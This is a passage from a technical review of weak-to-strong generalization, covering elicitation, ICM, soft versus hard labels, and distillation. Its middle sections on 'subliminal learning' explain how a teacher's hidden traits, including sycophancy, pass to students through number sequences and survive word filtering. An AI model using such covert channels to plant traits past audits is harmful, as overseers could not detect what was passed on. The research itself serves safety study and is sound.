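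A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations while the model stays fixed. If the probe does well, the activations already separate the classes simply. Burns and colleagues trained probes on last-layer activations and averaged the results over several language tasks. With true labels, a probe on the pretrained model reached 72%, while fine-tuning the whole model reached 82%. The pretrained model therefore did not represent most tasks in a fully linear form.

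They next fine-tuned the model on weak labels and trained a new probe on its activations, again with true labels. The probe reached 78% accuracy, closing 60% of the gap between 72% and 82%, and was noticeably more accurate than the fine-tuned student's own answers. Training on flawed labels had made the correct distinction easier to read from the student's activations, even where its answers did not reflect it.

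The six-point rise may reflect elicitation, with fine-tuning making existing knowledge more accessible. But the weak labels were mostly right, so they could also have taught the student new features. Running the same test on a student with random starting weights would help separate these explanations. The final probe also used true labels, so weak supervision alone did not produce the 78%.

In a related experiment, Burns and colleagues froze both teacher and student and trained only a new final layer for each. The results followed the same pattern as full fine-tuning, at lower accuracy. Training could not add features to these students, so any gain over the teacher depended on features learned in pretraining. That gain could still have come from averaging out the teacher's errors within those features.

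Their reward-modelling experiments come closer to testing the first prediction because the experiments changed what the student had learned before it saw the teacher's labels. They trained the student to predict the text of the conversations in the preference dataset, including the replies people had rated worst, without using the preference labels. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though they gave the ceiling model the same extra training. Some of the replies came from humans or stronger models, so the student may have learned more than familiarity with the topic. Even so, the result suggests the poor performance on reward modelling was partly due to the student's preparation.

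### AlexNet as a teacher for DINO

To avoid pretraining leakage, Burns and colleagues ran an experiment on images. They used AlexNet, which had 56.6% accuracy, to supervise two students pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. The students reached 60.7% and 64.2% accuracy.

AlexNet labelled images from ImageNet's validation set. The researchers trained a linear classifier on each student's frozen features using 40,000 of these images, and tested it on the remaining 10,000. Neither student had seen any class labels during pretraining, so their gains can't come from remembering labelled examples, as they might for a language model that has read similar questions.

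The experiment does not rule out error averaging. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each class had about 40 training images. If AlexNet were equally accurate on every class, it would label about 23 of the 40 correctly. If its wrong answers were also scattered across many other classes, the correct label would almost always be the most common one within each class. A classifier whose features put each class's images close together could then remove many of AlexNet's mistakes. In that case, DINO's pretraining would have grouped the images, and AlexNet's noisy labels would have identified the class of each group.

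Burns and colleagues do not specify whether the students trained on AlexNet's probabilities (soft labels) or only on its top class (hard labels). Soft labels could also have conveyed which of the 1,000 classes AlexNet treated as similar, much more information than the single number in a two-class task. The experiment therefore can't show that the gain would remain with hard labels.

The second student beat AlexNet by a wider margin than the first did, as the elicitation hypothesis predicts for a better-pretrained model. But the students also differed in architecture (the second was a vision transformer, the first a ResNet-50), and the second made 5 passes through the data while the first made 20. Fewer passes may have given it less opportunity to learn AlexNet's errors.

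### A gain that grows with pretraining

In theoretical work, researchers can vary a student's pretraining while keeping everything else the same. Moniri and Hassani (2025) do this for ridge regression in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Both teacher and student are linear models, and the student trains on the teacher's real-valued predictions for new inputs.

They first consider a student without pretraining. It can beat its teacher only if the teacher was trained with too little regularisation, which the student can make up for by using more. If the teacher's regularisation was already optimal or too strong, the student can never do better.

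They then give the student a direction $\hat\beta$ learned in pretraining, along which large weights carry almost no penalty. Its correlation with the true weights is $\zeta$, between 0 and 1. For large problems,

$$\text{student error}-\text{teacher error}\;\to\;\Delta-\zeta^2\Delta_\Gamma ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference without pretraining and $\Delta_\Gamma$ is never negative. Relevant pretraining can therefore only help, and it can produce a gain even when the teacher's regularisation is optimal.

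The size of the effect is easiest to see when the student is regularised so strongly that it can move only along $\hat\beta$. Moniri and Hassani simulated a problem with 500 dimensions and 2,000 labels for each model. Their formulas give an optimally regularised teacher an error of about 0.24, excluding noise in the test labels, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The student's error is about $1-0.94\,\zeta^2$. With $\zeta = 0.98$, this is 0.09, so the student removes more than half of the teacher's error. With $\zeta = 0.89$, it is 0.25, slightly worse than the teacher. A less restricted student could still gain something in that case, but it would need to rely more on the teacher's labels.

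Their second model has an easy skill and a hard one. The correct output is

$$y=\sigma_e(x\cdot\beta_e)+\sigma_h(x\cdot\beta_h),$$

where $\beta_e$ and $\beta_h$ are the directions a network must find in order to use each skill. The easy function has a linear trend, as $\sigma_e(z)=z$ does, so one step of gradient descent starts to reveal its direction. The hard function has no such trend. An example is $\sigma_h(z)=z^2-1$, which is equally high for large positive and large negative values of $z$.

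The teacher starts with random weights and learns only the easy direction in one training step. The student already has the hard direction from pretraining, so after one step on the teacher's labels, its weights line up with both. Moniri and Hassani compare this to holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which takes logical reasoning as well as vocabulary and grammar. Logical reasoning is hard to acquire but useful for many tasks, while vocabulary and grammar are simpler but specific to the language. A student that can already reason needs to learn only the vocabulary and grammar from the teacher.

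In this model, the student learns something new from the teacher. This differs from pure elicitation and from the theory of Shin and colleagues, in which the student learns the hard patterns from the teacher's labels. Without its pretraining, the student would have no advantage over the teacher on the hard part of the task. The theorem shows that the student's weights align with both directions, but it doesn't calculate the student's error. It also assumes that the student already has the hard skill. Moniri and Hassani warn that too much training on the teacher's labels could make the student forget that skill.

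A strong student gains less if it knows only what its teacher knows. According to Moniri and Hassani, Xue and colleagues propose that the gain depends on the overlap between the features the student learned in pretraining and those the teacher failed to learn. The student's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to predict its gain, because it doesn't show whether the student knows what its teacher lacks.

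### Choosing among concepts the student already has

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, describe elicitation as a choice among concepts. They treat a language model as a mixture of ways to respond, and examples in the prompt change how much weight each one receives:

$$P(y\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_k p(y\mid x,k)\;p(k\mid\text{examples},x).$$

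Here $k$ is a concept, such as a persona or a style of explanation. The weak teacher uses the right concept but executes it badly. In one example, the aim is to make a model talk like a pirate. Falcon 7B, a small language model, answers in the right voice but says that John Wayne, rather than Paul Newman, played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*.

Plain fine-tuning doesn't separate the concept from the teacher's mistakes. Somerstep and colleagues show this in a regression version of the problem, where training fits the teacher's labels while also pulling the student towards its original behaviour with strength $\eta$. If the teacher's errors are systematic, with squared bias $\epsilon_t^2$, and the original strong model has squared bias $\epsilon_o^2$ on the target task, then

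$$\text{student error}\ \ge\ \frac{\epsilon_t^2+\eta^2\epsilon_o^2}{(1+\eta)^2}+\text{a term that is never negative}.$$

Suppose both squared biases are 0.5 and $\eta = 1$. The student's error is then at least 0.25, so it can still beat its teacher, but more labels won't bring its error to zero. If the teacher's errors are random noise instead, a student trained only on the labels has no bias, and more labels reduce its error.

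Somerstep and colleagues instead propose putting some of the weak teacher's answers into a prompt as examples and asking the original strong model to answer the remaining training questions again. They then fine-tune the strong model on its new answers. In the Billy the Kid example, GPT-3.5 inferred the pirate voice from Falcon's answers but named Paul Newman.

In their model, the worse a concept predicts the examples, the more weight it loses. The right concept usually ends up with the most weight even when the examples contain systematic errors, because the other concepts fit them worse. Let $c$ be the overlap between the teacher's coefficients and the correct ones, from 0 to 1. Under the paper's assumptions, each example lowers the logarithm of the ratio of a wrong concept's weight to the right concept's weight by $2c/3$ on average. With $c = 0.5$ and 20 examples, this ratio typically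 falls by a factor of nearly 800.

The teacher's labels here are written answers without probabilities, so the student gets no direct information about the teacher's confidence. A few of these answers can be enough to select the concept, and the student supplies the facts. But the argument assumes that the student already has the right concept and that it treats the examples as independent. The researchers acknowledge that the second assumption is strong.

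### Distillation and weak-to-strong training in one theory

*What Makes a Strong Model?* focuses more on the order in which a model learns than on stored knowledge. Its teacher and student are linear models with fixed features, trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights one example at a time. SGD first learns the directions in which the features vary most. With limited data, it barely learns the low-variance directions.

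When the teacher is strong, its labels help the student learn lower-variance directions that it could not reliably learn from the same amount of raw data. This is the paper's account of ordinary distillation. When the teacher is weak, or has the same features as the student, the student can filter out noise left over from the teacher's training. The student's error has three parts in this theory:

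- a mismatch between the student's features and what the task requires
- noise inherited from the teacher
- error from the student's own training

Pretraining determines the student's features. If those features contain nothing relevant to part of the task, no set of labels can make up for it. The noise filtering, however, is closer to error averaging than to elicitation, and the paper finds it even when teacher and student are identical. A theory with fixed pretrained features can therefore explain a gain without assuming that the student had learned the answers in pretraining. The student always fits the teacher's real-valued outputs, so the analysis doesn't show what would change with hard labels.

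### Finding the answers without a teacher

If pretraining supplies nearly all the knowledge, a strong model should be able to do well without a teacher. Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) with an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the pretrained model. They then fine-tuned the model on those labels.

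ICM scores a set of labels $D$ as

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples})-I(D).$$

The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the others. Giving every example the same label would also make the labels easy to predict, so the second part, $I(D)$, counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both being labelled correct. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.

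Wen and colleagues used Llama 3 models to judge answers to maths problems and to questions about common misconceptions. Simple prompting was often no better than guessing, but ICM matched training on the correct labels. On a third task, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, ICM beat training on labels from crowdworkers. Because these results looked too good to be true, the team removed the correct labels from the data files and reran ICM. One researcher also replicated the findings with a different model and codebase.

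On the questions about misconceptions, ICM did somewhat worse than correct labels with an 8-billion-parameter model but about as well with a 70-billion-parameter one. This difference is expected if ICM elicits what the model already knows.

In another test, the model did worse with weak supervision than with none. The task was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right on about 60% of the test examples and 53.8% of the training examples. ICM reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels, while prompting the model with the human labels gave lower accuracy. The model could already do the task better than the people supervising it, and their mistakes made it less accurate.

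ICM still needs some human input. Each prompt names the concept, for example by asking whether a claim is true, and the contradiction rules depend on the task. This input does part of what a weak teacher's labels are meant to do in elicitation, but it can't specify an arbitrary preference. Wen and colleagues showed this by counting poems that mentioned the sun as better, while telling the model only to choose the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem didn't include mentioning the sun.

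If a weak-to-strong student has a high PGR on a task that the same model could do equally well with ICM, the teacher's labels may have contributed little beyond identifying the task. Wen and colleagues did not use the models from the original weak-to-strong experiments, so their accuracies can't show how much of those earlier gains depended on the teacher.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why such methods work. It treats the pretrained model as a prior, a starting estimate of which ways of answering are more likely. The most coherent way of answering has the shortest description under that prior. When a few labels fit many rules, choosing the most coherent rule acts as regularisation and reduces overfitting. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best prior available in practice because it has learned from the largest sample of data.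 A preference for poems about the sun would have a long description under that prior, so a student would need labels to learn it and would have more difficulty correcting mistakes in those labels.

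## Teacher traits that pass through outputs unrelated to the task

A student can acquire a teacher's traits from outputs that have no visible connection to those traits, an effect Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. In their experiments, for example, a student acquired its teacher's preference for one animal from outputs that never mentioned the animal. The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same parameters, as they do in one of the standard controls for weak-to-strong experiments.

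### Number sequences and extra outputs

The best-known experiments use lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers prompt a language model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and have it continue sequences like "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a student model on the completions, which never mention cats. Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed to the student reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed this in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

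Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, ran the test on the same Qwen model and collected 2,000 answers from each version about its favourite animal. The original model named cats 3.1% of the time, and a student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher did so 2.9% of the time. A student trained on numbers from the teacher biased towards cats named them 91.1% of the time, even though it was trained only on the teacher's text and not on its probabilities.

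Cloud and colleagues also designed an experiment with handwritten digits, using a network with ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs that have no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The researchers then test the student's digit outputs on real digits, although the student has never trained on digit images or labels.

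In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this with three extra outputs and 100 random seeds. The students averaged 55.3% accuracy, where guessing would give about 10%. In a smaller network, Li and colleagues reached 75.2%. The skill passed through the weights of the hidden layer, which both sets of outputs share, since accuracy was almost as high when they trained only that layer but stayed at chance when they froze it.

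### Why a shared starting point matters

Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters from which both the teacher and the student start, and let $\Delta$ be the change that training made to the teacher's parameters. For any input, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters at $\theta_0$. The student's loss is squared error.

1. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$.
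2. The gradient of half the squared difference, with respect to the student's parameters, is therefore about $-J^\top J\Delta$.
3. One gradient step of size $\eta$ moves the student by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$.
4. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

$$\Delta\cdot\left(\eta J^\top J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ \ge\ 0 .$$

The student's step can't point away from the teacher, whatever the input. The step's overlap with the teacher's direction is zero only if training left the teacher's outputs on that input unchanged.

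Suppose a model has two parameters, the teacher's training raised both by 1, and an unrelated output has derivatives $(2,-1)$ with respect to them. The teacher's output is then 1 higher than the student's. A step of size 0.1 moves the student by $(0.2,-0.1)$, so one parameter moves towards the teacher's value and the other moves away. The squared distance between their parameters still falls, from 2 to 1.85.

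If the teacher was trained with a single small gradient descent step on its training loss, then moving the student's parameters in the same direction lowers that loss for the student too, so the student gets slightly better at the teacher's task without training on it.

The result also holds for soft labels, and on average for sampled labels. It doesn't hold for labels that give only the teacher's most probable class, because training on them changes a student even when it is identical to its teacher. It also doesn't hold when the two models start from different parameters. The difference between their outputs then also reflects the distance between the starting points, which is unrelated to the trait and may be too large for the linear approximation.

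Kitkana and Arora point out that the argument covers a single step, so they tested whether the alignment lasts. At each step they compared the gradient for matching the extra outputs with the gradient for classifying digits. The two gradients pointed in broadly the same direction on 78% of steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. When they removed the aligned part of each update, digit accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student matched the extra outputs just as well. A very slight alignment was therefore enough to build up the skill over many steps.

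### When the base models differ

In the digit experiment, the effect disappeared when the student and teacher started from different random weights. Li and colleagues' student scored 9.5%, about the same as guessing. Cloud and colleagues also found no effect between models with independent starting weights, but later work has found exceptions in language models.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested which properties shared by teacher and student affect whether a trait passes between them. They used small Pythia and OLMo language models, which come in versions that differ in initial weights, training data or data order. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on the teachers' number sequences under many settings, and counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did.

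| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes, Pythia 160M and 410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures, Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

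All of these counts were well above chance. A shared start is therefore not necessary in language models, but it makes the effect much larger. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

Soft labels transferred preferences between models more readily. In this version, the student wrote continuations of ordinary text and the teacher supplied its full probability distribution over next tokens. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. As a weak teacher, the smallest Pythia model passed the preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters, but it picked up little of it from them as a student.

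But much of this transfer may be ordinary distillation. Although Tang and colleagues screened the text for animal words, the teacher's probabilities still covered those words at every position. They then limited the loss to the teacher's most likely tokens and excluded ten animal names. When teacher and student were the same model, transfer fell sharply but stayed above the control. Transfer from the 160-million-parameter model to the 410-million-parameter one almost disappeared, so the preference had mostly reached the larger student through the probabilities of the animal names.

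*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) offers an explanation for why the digit networks and language models behave differently. In the digit network, the trait passes through hidden layers that depend on the random starting weights. In a language model, a preference for one word can pass through the output matrix, which has a row of numbers for each token. Related words have similar rows, and separately trained models arrange them in similar ways. A student that learns to raise the probabilities of related words therefore also raises the probability of the word itself. When Madl removed a company's name from the loss, the student's probability for the name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its earlier value.

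Other traits in the same models depend more on the hidden layers. Madl found this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false claims. The student showed it at about 63% of the teacher's strength. Using a different base model may therefore block some traits better than others.

### Which outputs carry the trait

Only a few positions in the text may carry the trait. According to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues found that the trait passes through "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different biases choose different next tokens. Training on these alone preserved the transfer, and leaving them out weakened it. In the 2026 paper's own comparison of how likely each sequence was under biased and neutral prompts, five tokens accounted for about 70% of the total difference.

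If the labels are the teacher's most probable tokens, a trait can change a label only where it changes which token ranks first. Using these hard labels therefore removes much of the trait's signal, but the signal remains at those positions, called divergence tokens.

In some models, how often the teacher uses each number can be enough to transfer its bias. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in an unbiased model's completions with random draws that matched the biased teacher's frequencies. These sequences produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger, instruction-tuned models found that shuffling the teacher's numbers sharply reduced transfer, which suggests that order matters more in those models.

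How much of a trait passes to the student also depends on the prompts. Li and colleagues had a cat-loving teacher respond to three kinds of prompt. Its students chose cats 91% of the time after training on number sequences, 63% after training on responses to random gibberish and 34% after training on answers to medical questions. Ordinary task data might therefore transmit less than the number experiments suggest, though 34% is far above the 3% baseline.

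*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect to accidental connections in the weights. Adding the same random noise to the weights of both teacher and student strengthened the transfer, as this explanation predicts.

Even a choice between two responses can transmit a trait. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) shifted a student's animal preferences using only a biased judge's rankings of number lists that the student had written. The effect varied across animals, and the judge and student had the same base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that preference pairs selected with a similar scoring method also changed students built on different models. Although the labels in both methods were hard, the pairs were chosen using the teacher's or judge's probabilities.

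Researchers also disagree about how much the training method matters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. But Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they fine-tuned every weight of a Pythia model.

### The cost of sampling

In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared soft and sampled labels on the same text. Their teacher was a frozen language model plus a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to its internal activations to produce a preference. The student was the same frozen model but learned its own vector, so the researchers could directly measure how closely the two vectors matched.

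The student recovered the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred number sequences with soft labels, but fell well short even after tens of thousands with sampled labels. Given enough data, however, the two kinds of label gave almost the same gradient at the start of training.

Chen and colleagues explain this by separating the vector into directions. Let $\lambda$ measure how strongly the model's predictions on number sequences respond to a change in one direction. Training recovers the directions with high $\lambda$ first and those with low $\lambda$ much later. With $N$ sampled tokens, the squared error that sampling adds in each direction grows during training towards

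$$\frac{1}{N\lambda}.$$

For $N = 10{,}000$, this term is 0.01 when $\lambda = 0.01$ and 1 when $\lambda = 0.0001$. Soft labels have no such term, so longer training keeps bringing the student closer to the teacher.

Training on sampled labels therefore has a best stopping point. With 500 sequences, the student's error was lowest after 100 steps and had risen to 2.76 by step 1,000, on a scale where a student that has learned nothing scores 1. With 8,000 sequences, error was lowest after 880 steps. Drawing more completions from the same 500 prompts helped as much as adding new prompts, so the students were limited by the number of samples rather than the variety of prompts.

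The measured difference between the label types could thus be small early in training and large later. Chen and colleagues studied a student that learns a single vector, and it is uncertain whether the same explanation holds when fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights.

### Leaking memorised facts

In *Dataset distillation for memorized data*, soft labels leak memorised examples whether or not the student shares the teacher's initialisation. The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes. A teacher with $d$ weights can memorise up to about $2d$ random labels. Each soft label reveals one number, the teacher's exact logit for that input, which gives one linear equation in the $d$ weights. With $d$ independent equations, the student can solve for all the weights and recover every memorised label. For example, a teacher with 1,600 weights could memorise 3,000 labels, and a student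 given soft labels for 2,400 of them could work out the other 600.

Hard labels don't pass on what the teacher memorised about examples outside the student's training set. In a small network with three classes, a student trained on soft labels for 60% of the examples got about 50% of the remaining ones right. A student trained on the dataset's own labels got about 30%, no better than guessing. The teacher had memorised every label, so the dataset's labels matched its most probable classes, and the two students' training differed only in whether the labels were soft or hard.

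The study then tested GPT-2. The teacher memorised 6,000 random number sequences, each assigned to one of 1,000 classes. Students trained on the teacher's soft labels for 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences correctly classified roughly 21%, 52% and 65% of the held-out ones. Guessing would give 0.1%. The soft labels used a temperature of 20, and lower temperatures reduced the leak in the study's smaller models.

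Effects on ordinary text are smaller. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, distilled a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters into one with 1.4 billion. The teacher could reproduce 1,955 passages that a small model fine-tuned in the ordinary way could not. A student trained on soft labels reproduced 18 of these. A student trained on text that the teacher generated by always choosing the most likely token reproduced 50 passages of this kind.

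Hard labels were worse here, probably because a teacher that has memorised a passage writes it out, and the student then trains on the passage itself. The soft-label student also trained on the original passages, so this experiment doesn't measure leakage of unseen text. Hardening can prevent facts about other examples from leaking through the teacher's probabilities, but it can't remove a fact contained in the label itself.

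### Shared parameters in weak-to-strong experiments

Teachers and students of different sizes can't have the same parameters, so the theorem doesn't apply to ordinary weak-to-strong pairs. The Pythia results suggest that some traits could still pass between them, especially through soft labels. This transfer is probably weaker in two-class tasks, where a soft label is only one number. In Li and colleagues' digit experiment, accuracy rose sharply as the number of extra outputs increased from one to ten.

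The same-size student, by contrast, starts from the teacher's pretrained weights. Training on the teacher's labels can move it towards the teacher's fine-tuned weights, and so towards skills and errors that aren't evident from the labels. Its accuracy may therefore overstate how much an equally capable student with different initial weights would learn from the same labels.

This pull towards the teacher can't by itself explain a gain, by the exact-copy argument, and it could even hide one. If a same-size student only equals its teacher, the shared weights may have made the teacher's errors easier to copy, and a student of similar ability from another model family might have corrected some of them. Switching to hard labels would not necessarily solve the problem, because traits pass through number sequences even without probabilities. Using a student from a different model family should weaken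 the effect, but the soft-label results suggest that it would not always remove it.

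## Published results with hard labels and with soft labels

No published weak-to-strong experiment appears to have changed the label type while keeping the teacher, student, data and training method the same. The closest is a side experiment in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which used one student on one task.

### The closest direct comparison

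The task was slot filling, picking out details such as a time or a restaurant name from a request to a home assistant. The teachers were five small language models with 0.8 to 1.4 billion parameters. They learned the task from 2,000 requests with correct answers, then wrote answers for another 2,000. The student was Llama-2-7B. The teachers scored between 0.651 and 0.680 on SLU-F1, which gives partial credit for near matches, and the strong ceiling was 0.748.

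Cui and colleagues trained the student on three versions of the teachers' answers. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three runs, with PGR averaged over the five teachers.

| Label for each token | SLU-F1 | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's token alone | 0.656 ± 0.016 | −14.5% ± 20.4 |
| The same token, with a probability | 0.704 ± 0.025 | 45.3% ± 30.5 |
| Probabilities for the other tokens as well | 0.721 ± 0.013 | 66.8% ± 16.6 |

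They conclude that the student needs to learn how confident the teacher was, because the label may be wrong. The rise from the first row to the second is nearly three standard errors, so it is probably real, but the rise from the second to the third is only about one standard error and could be due to chance.

The probabilities in the last two rows depend partly on the student. Teacher and student split words into tokens differently, so the researchers could not copy the teacher's distribution directly. They multiplied the teacher's token probabilities to get a probability for each word, then divided it among the student's tokens according to the student's confidence. For example, suppose the teacher gives a word a probability of 0.5, and the student splits it into two tokens with confidences of 0.9 and 0.4. The method gives the tokens probabilities of about 0.77 and 0.65, which multiply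 to 0.5. For the third row, Cui and colleagues filled in the probabilities of the remaining tokens by rescaling the student's predictions. Any benefit from that step would come from the student's existing knowledge, not from the teacher's probabilities for the alternatives.

In the second row, if the other tokens had no weight, the label was a hard label weighted by confidence, much like the confidence-only control of Furlanello and colleagues. That control barely helped when the labels were true, but it could help more here because many labels were wrong. However, when Cui and colleagues also weighted each teacher's whole answer by its confidence, PGR fell from 66.8% to 24.1%.

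Using several teachers also blurs the difference between hard and soft labels. If three of five equally weighted teachers write one token and two write another after the same opening words, averaging their losses trains the student towards probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The student then learns something about uncertainty even though each label is hard.

The loss function also complicates the comparison. Cui and colleagues used a Bayesian loss, in which the student predicts a distribution over the opinions teachers might hold, and added a term that reinforces the student's own predictions. Their simpler baseline averaged ordinary cross-entropy over the five teachers and reached a PGR of 60.6% without that term. In the baseline's formula, the target is the token the teacher generated. If those targets carried no probabilities, then hard labels worked almost as well as the full method, and the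 negative result in the first row came from combining hard labels with the Bayesian loss.

The experiment is therefore some evidence that teacher confidence can help, but weak evidence of how much. Cui and colleagues reused the training settings of the strong ceiling and did not report tuning them for each label type. They also did not report the student's score before training. PGR on this task varied a lot between runs. With OPT-1.3B as the only teacher and no extra loss term, it averaged −6.6%, with a standard deviation of 71.5 percentage points.

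### Chess puzzles

Burns and colleagues used hard labels for chess. The model had to write the best move for a position in a puzzle from the website Lichess, whereas in the language tasks it chose between two options. The teacher labelled 50,000 puzzles at a temperature of 0, so it wrote its most likely next token at every step. The student made five passes through these puzzles.

With the smallest teachers, PGR was close to zero, and larger students did hardly any better than smaller ones. PGR rose substantially with better teachers and exceeded 40% when teacher and student were close in size. For a given teacher, PGR fell as the student got larger, the opposite of the trend on the language tasks.

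Some students with much weaker teachers finished below their own zero-shot score, the accuracy of the same model before fine-tuning. PGR's formula leaves out this score, so a positive PGR shows that the student beat its teacher but not that the teacher's labels helped it. Suppose a teacher solves 20% of the puzzles, the student solves 55% before training and 45% afterwards, and the ceiling is 80%. PGR is then 25/60, or about 42%, although training made the student 10 percentage points worse.

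Hard labels alone can't explain the low PGR with small teachers. Burns and colleagues also trained a chain of models, in which the smallest teacher labelled chess puzzles for a slightly larger model, that model labelled them for the next, and so on up to the final student. This raised PGR, especially for the largest students, even though both setups used hard labels. The size of the gap between teacher and student evidently mattered a great deal. In preliminary experiments, the same method brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modelling.

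The labels may not explain the difference between the chess and language results, because the two settings differ in other ways. A chess position usually has dozens of legal moves, while the language tasks have two classes. Burns and colleagues also used the weak labels to decide when to stop training on the language tasks, and the two settings draw on different parts of the models' pretraining. Any of these differences could affect how readily a student copies its teacher's mistakes. Reward modelling also used soft labels, yet its typical PGR of about 10% was well below the best chess results.

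The results of even a fair test on chess might not apply to the language tasks. A soft label in chess can show that the teacher ranked the best move second, but a two-class label cannot carry that information. Soft labels could therefore help a lot in chess and only a little on yes-or-no questions.

### Training on a teacher's written answers

A student that trains on text written by its teacher gets a hard label at every token. A 200-token solution to a maths problem therefore supplies 200 hard labels, most of them for intermediate steps.

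Developers commonly lower the sampling temperature and exclude unlikely tokens when generating these labels, so the labels are often neither the teacher's most probable tokens nor faithful samples from its probabilities. If a teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.6 changes them to about 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04. Sampling only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities total at least 90% then removes the third token. The average of many such labels is sharper than the teacher's soft label, so the student learns to be more certain than its teacher.

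Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, trained students on written solutions to maths problems. They used two benchmarks, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and the harder MATH. The teachers were small models trained to follow instructions, and the students were much larger models with pretraining only. The table gives accuracy in percent for plain training on the teacher's answers.

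| Teacher and student | Benchmark | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B to 70B | GSM8K | 74.8 | 75.2 | 80.36 | 7.2% |
| Llama 3, 8B to 70B | MATH | 23.8 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek, 7B to 67B | GSM8K | 48.36 | 62.39 | 75.66 | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek, 7B to 67B | MATH | 11.4 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 65.9% |

Three of the four students clearly outscored their teachers, so a student can outperform its teacher in text generation without seeing the teacher's probabilities. The Llama student's advantage on GSM8K is about 5 of the 1,319 test questions, well within the noise.

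How much the students learned from their teachers is much less clear, because Shi and colleagues do not report the students' scores before training. They note that a small model trained to follow instructions can outperform a larger pretrained model without such training. In that case, some of the student's improvement may come from learning the expected answer format. But if the 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model could solve more than 62.39% of the GSM8K problems before training, the weak answers made it worse, as happened to some of the chess students.

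The ceiling is also a less reliable reference point for written solutions. When Shi and colleagues kept only answers the teacher gave consistently, and later added some written by the trained student, PGR rose as high as 126.8%. A student can therefore do better with selected model-written solutions than with the correct solutions used for the ceiling, so a PGR of 50% on such a task doesn't mean the student has recovered half of what it could achieve.

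Results also depend on how much a hard label contains. Shi and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment with labels that gave only the final answer. The student scored 13.64%, below its teacher's 14.6%, against a ceiling of 30.93%. PGR was therefore negative, whereas it was positive when the hard labels included reasoning. The researchers suggest that written steps let the student check the working and learn how to break a problem down, while the student can learn only the mistake from a wrong final answer. The exact comparison is uncertain because the paper attributes these figures to DeepSeek but lists them alongside Llama 3's scores.

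The same study included three classification tasks: answering science questions, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and making ethical judgements. The researchers followed the procedure of Burns and colleagues for the science questions, so those labels were presumably soft. PGR under plain training ranged from 38% to 57% across the three tasks, with Qwen models of 1.8 billion parameters as teachers and 7 or 14 billion as students. This is within the 7% to 66% range for written maths solutions.

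Recent work on weak labels has tended to change which examples the student sees more than whether the labels are hard or soft. *Trust Functions* (2026), for example, treats identifying the correct weak labels as the main problem. If such a method uses the teacher's confidence to select examples, its gains can't be credited to hard labels alone.

### Image models

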